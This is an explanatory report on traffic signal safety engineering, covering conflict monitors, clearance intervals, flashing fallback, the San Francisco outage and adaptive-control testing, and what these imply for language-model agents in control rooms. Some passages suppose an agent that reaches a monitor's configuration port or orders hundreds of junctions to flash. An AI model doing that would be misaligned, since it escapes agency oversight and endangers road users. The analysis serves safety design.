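# What traffic management safety engineering implies for language-model agents in infrastructure control

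## How are signals and highway signs controlled, and where could a language model act?

Traffic management uses signals, signs and control-room staff to control vehicles and pedestrians on public roads. Software has done much of this work for decades. It sets how long a light stays green and, on some highways, the speed limit. A mistake can send two streams of vehicles into the same space, so road agencies have built hardware monitors, tests, fallback modes and operator procedures around the software. Researchers now propose giving some of these decisions to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Whether the existing safeguards would contain an LLM depends on where in the system it acts, and on how fast and how freely it can act there.

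### One junction through one cycle

Suppose a side street crosses a main road with a 40 mph limit, and the main road has green. A car on the side street stops over a loop of wire in the pavement. The car's metal changes the loop's inductance, and a detector unit in the roadside cabinet passes the change to the controller, the computer that switches the junction's lights. The controller stores a call, a record that a vehicle is waiting for a particular phase. A phase is a set of traffic movements that get green together, such as both directions of the side street. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) also counts the yellow and red that follow the green as part of the phase.

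The main-road green must last a minimum time before the side-street call can end it. Every phase has such a minimum because, as FHWA explains, a stopped driver needs time to start and get partway across before the yellow appears. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, gives 7 to 15 seconds as typical for a main road of this kind. After the minimum, each vehicle that reaches a main-road detector extends the green by a set passage time. If no vehicle arrives before that time runs out, the phase ends, or "gaps out". In heavy traffic no such gap comes, so a second timer, which started with the side-street call, ends the phase at its maximum green, typically 40 to 60 seconds. The maximum also limits the effect of a failed detector, which normally registers a vehicle all the time and would otherwise hold the green indefinitely.

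Pedestrians can also lengthen the green. Someone crossing the side street gets a walk signal, usually for at least 7 seconds, and then a flashing warning long enough for them to finish crossing, which is 11 seconds for 40 feet at 3.5 feet per second. The green lasts until the flashing ends, even if that exceeds the maximum.

Next comes the clearance interval, the yellow and all-red time that lets vehicles clear the junction before a conflicting movement gets green. FHWA gives this formula for its length in seconds:

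t + 1.47v / (2(a + 32.2g)) + (W + L) / 1.47v

The first two terms give the length of the yellow. They add a driver's reaction time t, usually 1 second, to the time a vehicle at speed v (in mph) needs to cover its braking distance. The braking distance assumes a deceleration a of 10 feet per second squared, corrected for the slope g. A driver too close to stop can therefore reach the junction before the light turns red. The last term gives the length of the all-red, which is the time a vehicle of length L, about 20 feet, takes to clear a junction of width W. On a level 40 mph approach to a 70-foot junction, the formula gives 3.9 seconds of yellow and 1.5 seconds of all-red.

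Engineers calculate the yellow and all-red durations in advance from the speed and layout of the road, and the durations do not change with live traffic. National guidance puts the yellow at 3 to 6 seconds, as does the Delaware Administrative Code. The evidence for the all-red is weaker than its routine use suggests. FHWA cites a study for Minnesota's transport department in which crash rates fell for about a year after the all-red was introduced, but the reduction did not last.

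The lamps switch in fractions of a second. The controller puts out a 12-volt signal, and a load switch in the cabinet converts it to the 120 volts that light a lamp, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment*. Controllers that keep detailed logs record such events to the nearest tenth of a second, the National Academies note. A separate conflict monitor checks the lamp circuits and forces the junction into flashing operation if conflicting greens come on. In one older model, according to EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual*, a steady conflict typically has to last 350 milliseconds before the monitor detects it.

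### From the cabinet to the control room

The junction just described is actuated, so detectors vary the length of its green lights. Pre-timed signals repeat fixed intervals and need no detectors. Either kind can run on its own. FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study* arranges a signal system as a pyramid, with local control at the base, then detection, communication, coordination between junctions, and advanced applications such as adaptive control at the top. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, but a signal with power and basic programming still works in a rudimentary way when everything above it has failed.

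Engineers coordinate neighbouring signals by giving them the same cycle time, which is the time it takes to serve all the phases once. They then stagger the greens, by an amount called the offset, so that vehicles released at one junction meet a green at the next. Traditionally, engineers prepare several such plans and the system switches between them by time of day. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (UK Department for Transport, 1999) estimates that these plans degrade by about 3% a year as traffic changes.

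Adaptive signal control is software that adjusts signal timing continuously from measured traffic. SCOOT, the British system that the leaflet describes, is in use in over 350 towns and cities by the count on TRL Software's *SCOOT* page. Its central computer takes data from detectors at the upstream end of each road link, predicts delays and stops, and tests small changes in timing against the prediction. It makes three kinds of change, each on its own clock:

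- At every change of green from one group of movements to another, it can move the change earlier or later by 1 to 4 seconds.
- Once a cycle, it can shift a junction's offset by 4 seconds.
- Every five minutes, or every two and a half when cycle times are rising rapidly, it can alter the cycle time of a whole region by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, with the aim of holding the critical junction at 90% saturation.

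The Department for Transport estimated that SCOOT cuts delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans and by 20% compared with typical ones. Results elsewhere vary widely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* lists weekday travel-time savings of up to 51% in a pilot around Phoenix and a reduction of just over 9% across eight corridors in Florida.

Most adaptive systems work on top of the settings in the cabinet rather than replacing them, as FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* points out, and cannot make up for badly chosen ones. Agencies also need to keep the backup plans in the controllers current, because signals fall back to these simpler plans when the adaptive software fails.

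Operators work one level up, in the traffic management centre, a control room where they watch roads and run signs, signals and incident response. SCOOT does not need their full-time attention, so they mostly handle exceptions, on a timescale of minutes. For example, they can favour a bus route, or hold traffic back from a crowded town centre once the links there pass a set level of saturation.

Highways have no signal phases to switch, so the centre works largely through signs. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that was put in charge of 67 sign controllers on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The software communicates with the centre and can change the posted speed limits every 30 seconds.

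Incidents take the longest and involve the most organisations. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (Brummond, Murillo and Ice, 2019) includes messages that an emergency vehicle sends to request right of way at a signal, that railway equipment sends to report whether a track is occupied, and that one agency's signal system sends to request that another's operate a device. Some responses are prepared in advance. A fire station can push a button to start a "green wave" along a set route, and SCOOT can start a preset diversion when a bridge closes. For an unforeseen event, a police officer usually travels to the junction and takes over the signal. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes this as labour-intensive and slow. Detection and dispatch take minutes, and clearing a serious crash can take hours.

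Higher levels of traffic control work on longer time scales and with different kinds of information. Control at the signal lamps involves voltages and timing in milliseconds. In incident response, much of the information is language (phone calls, police logs, messages between agencies), and a delay of several seconds seldom matters. A language model could therefore help most in incident response, where its slowness does the least harm.

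### What makes a language-model agent different

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the preceding text to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually draws the next token from those probabilities. An LLM agent is a program in which the model chooses actions, calls software tools and receives the results. In a control room, the tools might query the detector database, run a traffic simulator and load a signal plan. In their review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly require the model to have a substantive role in the work, and they exclude interfaces that merely put another program's numbers into words.

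The actuated controller in the example above is a fixed program. Given the same calls and settings, it produces the same sequence of lights, and an engineer can identify the timer that ended a green. A controller trained by reinforcement learning gets its rule by trial and error. Training software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts a neural network towards those that earn a higher score. No one writes the rule down, but the controller still has few inputs and outputs. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, each sign controller receives five numbers (speed and occupancy from two sensors, and the limit selected for the next sign downstream) and returns one of five speed limits from 30 to 70 mph. Testers can test a large part of the range of possible inputs.

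They cannot do so with an LLM agent, because its input may be any text. That is also why an agency would want one. As Wei and colleagues argue, the range of possible incidents is far wider than engineers can specify in advance, and a model that reads a plain description needs no separate rule for each. But the model can answer identical requests differently, and its answers can be false. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns green time to an approach blocked by a crash.

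Response time also varies, growing with the length of the text the model writes and the number of tools it calls. Wei and colleagues hold that phase changes require a response within a second and that LLMs are too slow for this. That is right for ending a green at a gap in traffic, but it seems too strict for choosing the next phase. A green lasts at least several seconds, so a program can work on the next choice during that time, although its traffic data will be a few seconds old. The harder problem is the occasional reply that comes very late or never. Sabir and colleagues would leave fast safety-critical control loops to verified controllers whenever nobody can bound the model's delay or uncertainty.

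### Four degrees of authority

How much harm an agent could do depends heavily on which commands it may send. The main possibilities are four degrees of authority, and in all of them the agent has no direct access to the lamps and cannot alter a clearance interval.

At **degree 1**, the agent advises an operator in the traffic management centre. It might read a crash report and the detector data and recommend a diversion, which the operator then orders or declines. Nothing changes on the road unless the operator orders it, so the protection is only as good as the operator's attention and knowledge of the situation.

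At **degree 2**, the agent itself chooses among approved plans. It might load the stadium plan when a match runs late, or start the preset diversion for a closed bridge. Engineers have checked each plan beforehand, but a sequence of approved plans can still work badly, as it did with much simpler software. The first adaptive systems picked plans from a library according to measured flow, and the next generation computed new plans from current counts. According to the Department for Transport, the frequent changes often disrupted traffic, and both methods did worse than switching plans at fixed times. An agency that grants degree 2 would therefore want to limit how often the agent can switch plans.

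**At degree 3, the model changes timing parameters within limits.** Wei and colleagues' "virtual traffic police" officer is an LLM that receives the time, place and type of an incident and adjusts parameters of a conventional adaptive controller, such as the saturation flow, the rate at which a lane can discharge vehicles on green. If a crash blocks part of a lane, the LLM lowers that lane's saturation flow, and the controller keeps computing signal timings at its usual speed. If the LLM replies slowly, the controller uses the old parameters a little longer. Limits on each parameter stop absurd values, but a plausible value for the wrong lane would pass.

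**Degree 4: choosing the next phase directly.** In *ProcessLight* (2026), an LLM agent at each junction receives the traffic conditions at every switching step, writes out its reasoning and then chooses one phase from a predefined set. Each phase contains only movements that do not conflict, so no single choice can give green to crossing streams. Repeated bad choices could still leave a side street waiting through successive greens for other traffic. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) calls direct real-time control by an LLM problematic because the task is safety-critical and time-sensitive. It proposes instead that a forecasting program suggest whether to extend the current phase or switch, the LLM serve as a "decision-support layer", and a safety filter screen the actions. Despite that label, the agent has more than advisory authority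 if its answer can change the phase without going through an operator.

A higher degree means finer and more frequent control, but not always greater possible harm. A wrong plan at degree 2 can disrupt traffic across a whole district, while a wrong phase at degree 4 affects one junction until the next switching step. Sabir and colleagues instead grade authority by who carries out the action. Their grades are no authority (A0), implementation by someone else (A1), bounded execution by the agent (A2), and repeated execution within a declared operating envelope (A3), meaning the places, conditions and actions that the agency allows. Degree 1 matches A1. The other three degrees can each be A2 or A3, depending on whether the agency permits an occasional action or continuous operation. Their review covers 42 groups of studies up to August 2026, and none had reached sustained routine use on real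 roads at any grade.

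## What keeps a traffic signal safe when its controller fails?

At a junction, an LLM agent with any of the four degrees of authority would act through the controller in the roadside cabinet, and that controller can itself fail. Eberle Design's *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor NEMA TS-2 MMU2 Enhanced Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2016) lists controller faults, load-switch faults and wiring mistakes as causes of conflicting lights. The cabinet's conflict monitor guards against all three because it can override the controller's command of the lamps. If two conflicting greens come on together, the monitor must switch the junction to flashing operation within about half a second, and the lights keep flashing until someone resets the monitor.

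### How a monitor stops two greens

Suppose the main road has a green light and a load switch for the side street sticks, turning on the side street's green as well. The monitor is wired to every lamp circuit at the terminals where the street cables leave the cabinet, so it measures the voltage on the lamp cables regardless of what the controller commanded. NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), a US electrical manufacturers' association equipment standard known as TS 1, sets the thresholds. A green, yellow or walk circuit counts as on above 25 volts and off below 15, while a red circuit needs about 60 volts to count as on. The monitor can therefore mistake a weak stray voltage for a green but not for a red, so a measurement error is more likely to cause unnecessary flashing than to leave a conflict undetected.

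The monitor then looks up the two circuits in a table of permitted pairs. In many monitors the table is a small circuit board called the programming card. A technician solders one wire onto it for each pair of channels that may be green together. A channel is the group of lamp circuits that serves one movement. A 12-channel monitor has 66 possible pairs, and it treats every pair without a wire as a conflict. The sample card in TS 1, for an eight-phase junction, has wires for only 8 of the 28 pairs of phases. If the technician forgets a wire, the junction starts flashing and people notice. An extra wire is more dangerous because it turns off the check for that pair with no visible sign.

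Next, the monitor times the overlap. Under TS 1 it must ignore a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds, to avoid false alarms from ordinary switching, and it must trip if the conflict lasts 450 milliseconds. Between those limits it may do either. The *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working-group draft from the associations of state highway officials, transportation engineers and manufacturers (AASHTO, ITE and NEMA), sets the upper limit at 500 milliseconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres in half a second, so a collision is still possible. But the monitor acts before a stopped driver on the side street, with the usual reaction time of 1 second, starts to move.

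When the monitor trips, it releases a relay that disconnects the lamps from the load switches and connects them to a flasher. In the ATC design, the relay coil carries current only during normal operation, so the lamps also switch to the flasher if the monitor loses power. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, requires every signal to have an independent flasher that keeps the lamps flashing even with both the controller and the monitor removed.

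A conflict fault also latches, meaning it persists after the conflict has ended. Under TS 1, even a power cut does not clear it. A technician has to press a button on the monitor's front panel, and the controller cannot clear the fault and try again.

### Faults, time limits and tests

TS 1 monitors look for conflicting greens, missing lamp voltages and failing power supplies. The newer standard is TS 2, whose current edition is NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), and its monitor goes by the name of malfunction management unit. According to Econolite's *MMU2-16E Datasheet* (2019), this unit also detects two colours lit at once on a channel, clearance intervals that are too short, and failures of the controller or of the monitor's own processor. The ATC draft covers much the same faults and gives these limits:

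| Fault | NEMA, TS 1 | AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, ATC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting channels on together | Ignore below 200 ms, trip at 450 ms | Ignore below 200 ms, trip at 500 ms |
| No lamp voltage on a channel | Ignore below 700 ms, trip at 1,000 ms | Ignore below 1,200 ms, trip at 1,500 ms |
| Two colours on one channel | No check | Ignore below 200 ms, trip at 450 ms |
| Lamps differ from the controller's report | No check | Ignore below 1,400 ms, trip at 1,600 ms |
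| Yellow too short | No check | Trip below 2.7 s |
| No message from the controller | No check | Trip after 600 ms |

The last row matters for any complicated program because a crashed computer may leave the lights frozen in a legal display. In a TS 2 cabinet, the controller and the monitor exchange messages about every 100 milliseconds. Under the ATC draft, a junction that flashes because the controller stopped sending messages can return to normal automatically once they resume, but the third such failure in 24 hours latches. A separate circuit checks the monitor's processor, expecting a pulse at least every 50 milliseconds, and sets the junction flashing if none arrives for 500 milliseconds.

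Technicians test monitors by creating faults on purpose. In the City of Toronto's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), a police officer directs traffic while the technician pulls out load switches to see whether the monitor reports a missing red on each channel. The technician then steps the controller through every display it can produce and, at each one, applies mains voltage to every lamp circuit that ought to conflict with it. Some displays occur only in particular signal plans, so a full test may mean loading several plans.

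The City of Toronto warns that a monitor with faulty voltage thresholds, or one that behaves erratically in heat or cold, can still pass a test. Eberle Design recommends testing monitors at least once a year. A defect that the self-checks miss can stay hidden until the next test, because a monitor that can no longer trip looks the same from outside as one that has had no reason to.

### How long the clearance interval has to be

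The monitor reacts to conflicting greens after they appear. In normal operation the clearance interval keeps the two streams apart, and the controller has to time it correctly. The formula given earlier for US units splits into two parts in metric ones:

Y = t + v / (2a + 2Gg)

R = (W + L) / v

Y is the yellow interval and R is the all-red interval. As before, t is the reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the junction width and L the vehicle length, but the units are now metres and seconds. G is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and g is the slope as a decimal, positive uphill.

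On a level road, a driver who approaches at 20.1 m/s (45 mph), reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3.05 m/s² needs 86.3 metres to stop (vt + v²/2a = 20.1 + 66.2). At 20.1 m/s the car covers that distance in 4.3 seconds, so the yellow should last that long. On a 4% downhill slope, where braking is less effective, it should last 4.8 seconds. If the junction is 20 metres wide and the vehicle 6.1 metres long, the all-red should last 1.3 seconds.

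### What the monitor guarantees, and what it cannot see

The monitor's checks don't depend on whether a fixed timer, a neural network or an LLM chose the phases, because the output of each is a set of voltages on the same terminals. The monitor is a separate device, so a software error in the controller does not normally disable it. A technician can completely test its conflict rule, which is a short list of yes-or-no entries, whereas nobody can test every text that an LLM might receive. The monitor also controls the relay, so once it has tripped, no command from the controller can keep two conflicting greens lit. An agency could therefore let an untrusted program control the phases and still be fairly confident that conflicting greens would last no more than half a second.

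Newer monitors are somewhat less separate than this suggests. In Eberle Design's unit, the controller can turn off the check for missing lamps by changing one bit in its routine message, although the manual describes no such override for the conflict check. The unit has an Ethernet port, and a technician can configure some of its functions from a computer. An agency that relies on the monitor to contain an LLM agent would have to keep the agent off that connection. The permitted pairs are safer in this model because they are still set by soldered wires, whereas the ATC design stores them as data on a removable memory key.

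The monitor gives clearance intervals much weaker protection. It applies the same 2.7-second minimum yellow everywhere, but the road in the example needs 4.3 seconds. Suppose a faulty program cut that yellow to 2.8 seconds and left the all-red at 1.3. The monitor would detect no fault. But a driver about 86 metres away when the yellow appeared, just too close to stop at the design braking rate, would reach the junction 1.5 seconds after the light turned red, when the cross street had already been green for 0.2 seconds.

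Pedestrians are even more exposed, because for a walk signal the monitor checks only that a minimum time passes before a conflicting green. The pedestrian in the earlier example needed 11 seconds to cross. With a 2.7-second minimum, the conflicting green could start when that pedestrian was less than a quarter of the way across.

The controller's stored timings have to prevent both errors. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, the flashing Don't Walk has a fixed length, as do the yellow and all-red. An agent that sends requests to a conventional controller leaves these timings in place. If the agent's software replaced the controller's program, only the monitor's coarse minimum would remain.

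Other hazards can arise when every display is legal. Neither TS 1 nor the ATC draft sets a maximum length for a green, so a main road could stay green all afternoon while drivers waiting on the side street gave up and went through on red. A conventional controller prevents this with its maximum-green timer, but only if the program that chooses the phases cannot override the timer.

The monitor also cannot detect queues, because it has no information about traffic. Suppose two junctions are 140 metres apart and each queued car takes up 7 metres, so the road between them holds 20 cars per lane. If one car per lane crosses the first junction every 2 seconds and the second junction is red, the road fills in 40 seconds. The queue then blocks the first junction, and cross traffic there cannot move even on green. Each monitor detects a normal sequence of lights throughout. Research on false traffic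 data has found harm of this kind, in which a controller responds to nonexistent traffic and delays real vehicles.

A monitor measures voltage, not light, so it also generally misses a single burnt-out bulb, as the U.S. Access Board points out. Some agencies, including New York's transport department, require an additional current check to catch these failures.

### Is flashing a safe state?

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter on a fault and stay in without serious harm. Flashing red comes close to this for a single junction. Every driver has to stop, and cars then cross at low speed, so a mistake is likely to do less damage than a false green at 45 mph. Road traffic has this advantage over systems such as aircraft in flight, which cannot stop. But flashing red leaves drivers to work out who goes first, a task the signal normally performs. Equipment standards specify how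 quickly a junction must start flashing, but they don't estimate how many crashes will follow.

The colours that a signal flashes after a malfunction affect the risk. *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), calls for all-red flashing in every malfunction. Flashing yellow on the main road and red on the side street lets main-road drivers continue without stopping, but side-street drivers must then judge gaps in fast traffic. TxDOT warns that this pattern can also confuse drivers who are used to all-red flashing. The definition of malfunction flashing in the Florida transport department's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (FDOT, 2009) covers both patterns.

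How flashing signals affect delay depends mostly on how busy the junction is. TxDOT says planned flashing at night can reduce delay at pre-timed signals, where drivers would otherwise wait at a red light while nobody crosses. This is weak evidence about delay during malfunctions, which also happen at rush hour and, in Texas, should produce a flashing red on every approach. When traffic is heavy, all-red flashing makes every car stop and take its turn, so queues grow and can reach the next junction.

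Flashing can be safe at one junction but harmful across a city. The ATC draft lets the controller order the monitor to start flashing, which is sensible if the controller's software detects an internal fault. An LLM agent with access to that command could also send it to a hundred junctions during rush hour. Every monitor would be working as designed, but the resulting congestion would delay ambulances.

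A flasher also needs electricity, so in a power cut without a backup supply, the lamps go dark and drivers have to notice the unlit signal. The ATC draft requires the junction to flash for a set period of 6 to 16 seconds after power returns, before it resumes normal operation, which gives drivers some warning.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power across much of San Francisco. At its peak, the outage affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Signals went dark at major junctions, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

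According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes also requests confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

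A small excess of requests can cause this. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the most recent will wait half an hour for a reply, even though every answer is quick and correct. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many cars stalled, so the 7,000 crossings are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

The confirmation backlog may not fully explain why the cars stalled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account does not mention. A car that depends on remote help can lose its connection in the same event that makes it need help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular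 cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on the afternoon of 21 December, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025). The company has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

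The same problem could arise in a traffic management centre. An LLM agent that asks an operator to confirm each unusual action might send a few requests on an ordinary day, but hundreds within a minute of a power cut. An agency would need to decide in advance what the agent does while its requests go unanswered, and test that behaviour with many junctions failing at once.

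## How do agencies test adaptive signal control before and after it goes live?

When US road agencies buy adaptive signal control, they use a routine for deciding in advance what the software should do when something fails, and for testing that it does so. The routine begins with a list of what operators need and is supposed to end with measurements of traffic after the system goes live. It does not guarantee a good system. Adaptive control has shortened journeys on some roads and lengthened them on others, and Illinois switched one system off two years after installing it.

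### The federal rule and the model documents

Part 940 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a systems engineering analysis for every intelligent transportation project that uses highway trust funds. In practice, an agency lists what the system has to do before it chooses a product, then checks the product against the list. The rule dates from 2001 and was still in force in July 2026, according to *Intelligent Transportation System Architecture and Standards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

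*Systems Engineering for ITS Projects* (Knopp, 2022), a memo to FHWA's field offices, lists seven things that a systems engineering analysis must contain, including each agency's responsibilities, the requirements, the alternatives, the testing procedures and the resources needed to run the system afterwards. None of the seven sets a minimum level of performance, so a project can meet them all and still make traffic worse.

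Riskier projects require more documentation. Knopp counts a project as low-risk if, among other things, its users know the technology, it needs no new software or interfaces, and the technology has already met documented requirements. Such a project can reuse existing documents. The rule does not cover routine operations or upgrades to existing signals.

For adaptive control, FHWA published model documents that agencies can adapt to their own roads. The 2019 set by Brummond and colleagues has since replaced them but keeps the same four parts:

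- The concept of operations describes who will run the system, where, and in what situations.
- The requirements turn each need into statements that someone can check.
- The verification plan sets out how to check that the delivered system meets the requirements.
- The validation plan sets out how to measure whether the system achieves what the agency wanted from it.

Suppose an agency wants shorter queues on a side street and requires the software to stay within a maximum green time on the main road. If the software never exceeds the maximum, it passes verification on that point, but it still fails validation if the side-street queues are as long as before.

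A traceability matrix is a table that links each requirement to the need behind it. FHWA also wants every requirement to have its own test case, so a reader can follow the links in both directions and find needs that have no requirement and requirements that have no test. For even moderately complex systems, USDOT's *Use Model Systems Engineering (SE) Documents for Deployment of Adaptive Signal Control* recommends an outline verification plan, a detailed plan that maps requirements to test cases, and a report of the results.

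### One requirement, from need to test

One of the needs in FHWA's model documents concerns failure. If equipment, communications or software fails, operators need the signals to fall back to time-of-day plans or to isolated operation without disrupting traffic. The matching requirement in the sample table from FHWA reads: "The ASCT shall operate non-adaptively when adaptive control equipment fails." (ASCT stands for adaptive signal control technology.)

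"Equipment fails" is too vague to test, so the table breaks the requirement down. The system must stop adapting when a detector the agency has named fails, when the number of failed detectors at one controller or in a group of signals "exceeds a user-defined value", or "when a user-defined communications link fails". Each condition has its own line because FHWA tells agencies to put one statement in each requirement and to avoid words such as "and" and "but". If a system met only half of a combined requirement, the tester would not know whether to pass it.

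Suppose an agency wants a junction to keep adapting with up to two failed detectors per controller. To test this, a technician unplugs detectors one at a time. The junction should keep adapting after the first two and switch to its time-of-day plan after the third. FHWA would call this a demonstration, since it needs no external test equipment. The other methods in its guidance are visual inspection, analysis of results, and tests with instruments such as a voltmeter.

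The unplugging test does not measure whether the switch to the fallback disrupts traffic. The original need mentions disruption, so the agency has to check that separately. The test also covers only failures that the system detects. A detector that miscounts cars but keeps reporting would not trigger the fallback.

Operators can also turn off adaptive control themselves. Under the sample requirements, the system must operate non-adaptively "when a user manually commands the ASCT to cease adaptive operation", and the operator can do the same for a single group of signals. A schedule or another computer system can trigger the change too. The adaptive software must keep each phase's green time between the minimum and maximum set by the agency, and it may not block timings that agency policy has fixed in the local controller.

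### An Illinois system that passed and was switched off

Illinois used FHWA's model documents to buy adaptive control for six signals on Neil Street in Champaign. According to Benekohal and Armstrong's volume of *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (2019), the purchase took 14 months instead of the planned three. Of the three bids, one was incomplete and another failed a mandatory requirement about synchronising with a neighbouring signal, which left a product called SynchroGreen. Installation began in April 2015, and the team accepted the system that November, after the vendor adjusted it several times.

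In the final report of *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues (2019) first compared traffic in 2015, after the installation, with traffic in 2013, before it. They rated 83 cases, each one approach to a junction at one time of day, by combining traffic volume, delay and queue length. Traffic improved in 41% of cases, did not change in 30% and got worse in 29%. Side streets improved more than Neil Street. But other conditions could also have changed in those two years, and traffic volume had risen significantly in a third of the cases.

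The second comparison was an on/off trial. The signals ran on their old timed plans in February and March 2017 and on adaptive control in April, after the vendor had retuned the software. The two periods were only weeks apart, so long-term changes in traffic mattered much less. This time traffic improved in 5% of 56 cases, did not change in 32% and got worse in 63%. Heavier traffic cannot explain the result, because volume fell significantly in 21% of cases and rose in only 7%. Northbound drivers in the morning peak took 45 seconds longer to travel the corridor, and southbound drivers in the evening peak took 52 seconds longer. The researchers found possible causes, including miscounted traffic, for 20 of the 35 cases that got worse, but could not explain the other 15.

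The researchers also watched one side street, Kirby Avenue, in the evening peak. In one cycle on 11 April, 28 cars were waiting when the light turned green and 12 were still there when the green ended, although Neil Street had 15 to 18 seconds of green that no car used. Over three evenings, adaptive control left cars waiting in 40 of 78 cycles, about the same rate as the timed plan, which had done so in 15 of 29 cycles on one evening. The state had bought the software to move spare green to the street that needed it, and it failed to do that here.

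A different fault appeared when police took over the signal for a concert and ran cycles of up to 402 seconds. The system's log recorded any cycle longer than 255 seconds as two. (255 is the largest number that fits in one byte.) Cycles there normally last about two minutes, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably have missed this.

The state switched the system off permanently on 5 May 2017, mainly because it was uncertain about maintenance and about how the system would perform in a full or partial failure, which the fallback requirement covers. In the system's last week, engineers had also seen erratic changes they could not explain. Benekohal and colleagues point out that the old timed plans were already close to the best that timed plans can do. Any adaptive system would therefore have struggled to beat them.

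### Where adaptive control has saved time

Results elsewhere also depend on what the adaptive system replaced. USDOT's *Adaptive signal control systems installed on two corridors in Colorado* (2014) reports that weekday travel times improved by 6 to 9%. FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021) reviews a study by Hutton and colleagues, who found savings of up to 39% on a 12-signal road in Lee's Summit, Missouri, depending on the direction and time of day. It also reviews a study by Tian and colleagues, who compared adaptive control with optimised timed plans on a road in Las Vegas and found no significant improvement in normal traffic. The British estimates for SCOOT also show a smaller benefit over up-to-date plans than over typical ones.

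A large saving may therefore mean only that the old plans were out of date. To measure what adaptation itself adds, an agency should first retime its signals and use the new plans as the baseline. Traffic in the two periods also has to be similar, which FHWA describes as one of the main challenges of such evaluations. Simulation avoids that problem by repeating exactly the same traffic, but the traffic is artificial.

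### Did crashes fall?

Crashes are harder to evaluate than delay because they are rare. The simplest method is to count crashes before and after installation and divide the second count by the first. The result is a crude crash modification factor, where 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes and 1.2 means 20% more.

A simple before-and-after comparison of crashes attributes every change to the new signals, including those caused by weather, fuel prices or safer cars. Researchers therefore compare the results with those at similar junctions that did not get the new system. If crashes fell by 10% at those junctions, they would probably have fallen by about 10% at the others without the new signals.

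Crash counts vary by chance from year to year. If an agency picks junctions because they have just had a bad year, their counts will tend to fall the next year even if nobody changes the signals. A comparison group removes this regression to the mean only if its junctions had an equally bad crash record.

The empirical Bayes method corrects for this by combining a junction's own count with the number that a statistical model predicts for junctions of the same size and traffic:

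expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

k measures how much crash rates differ between junctions with the same model inputs. A larger k gives the prediction less weight. FHWA's model for all crashes in Florida had a k of 0.13. Suppose a junction there had 16 crashes in the year before installation and the model predicts 10. Then w is 0.43, and the expected number for the next year is 13.4, assuming that traffic stays the same. If 13 crashes happen after installation, the simple method shows a 19% reduction, but the corrected one shows only 3%.

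*Safety Analysis and Crash Modification Factors of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Osorio and Benekohal, 2019) applied this method to Neil Street. FHWA's 2021 study was much larger, with 191 junctions in Florida, Texas and Virginia. In Florida, 42 of the junctions could serve as a comparison group because they got adaptive control only in 2017, after the crash data ended. Their agencies had also judged them suitable for adaptive control, so they were a good match in that respect. Texas and Virginia had no comparison group, so the researchers compared crashes after installation with each state's earlier trend.

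| Study and place | Junctions with adaptive control | Compared with | All crashes | Particular types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHWA, Florida | 45 | 42 similar junctions | Up 4%, not significant | Angle crashes up 21%, significant by one method only |
| FHWA, Texas | 25 | Earlier trend | No significant change | Rear-end crashes down 44% |
| FHWA, Virginia | 68 | Earlier trend | Down 13%, significant at the 10% level | Fatal and severe crashes down 36%, angle crashes down 40% |
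| Osorio and Benekohal, Illinois | 6 | Empirical Bayes prediction | Almost no change | Multi-vehicle fatal and injury crashes down 33%, not significant |

Virginia's results look best, but its study design was weaker than Florida's. Anything else that made Virginia's roads safer around 2012, when most of its systems went in, would be counted as a benefit of the signals. Both states used the same product, InSync, yet angle crashes fell in Virginia and may have risen in Florida. The Florida increase was statistically significant under empirical Bayes, which treats the model's prediction as exact, but not under a full Bayesian analysis, which allows for error in the model and gave a range from 5% fewer angle crashes to 61% more.

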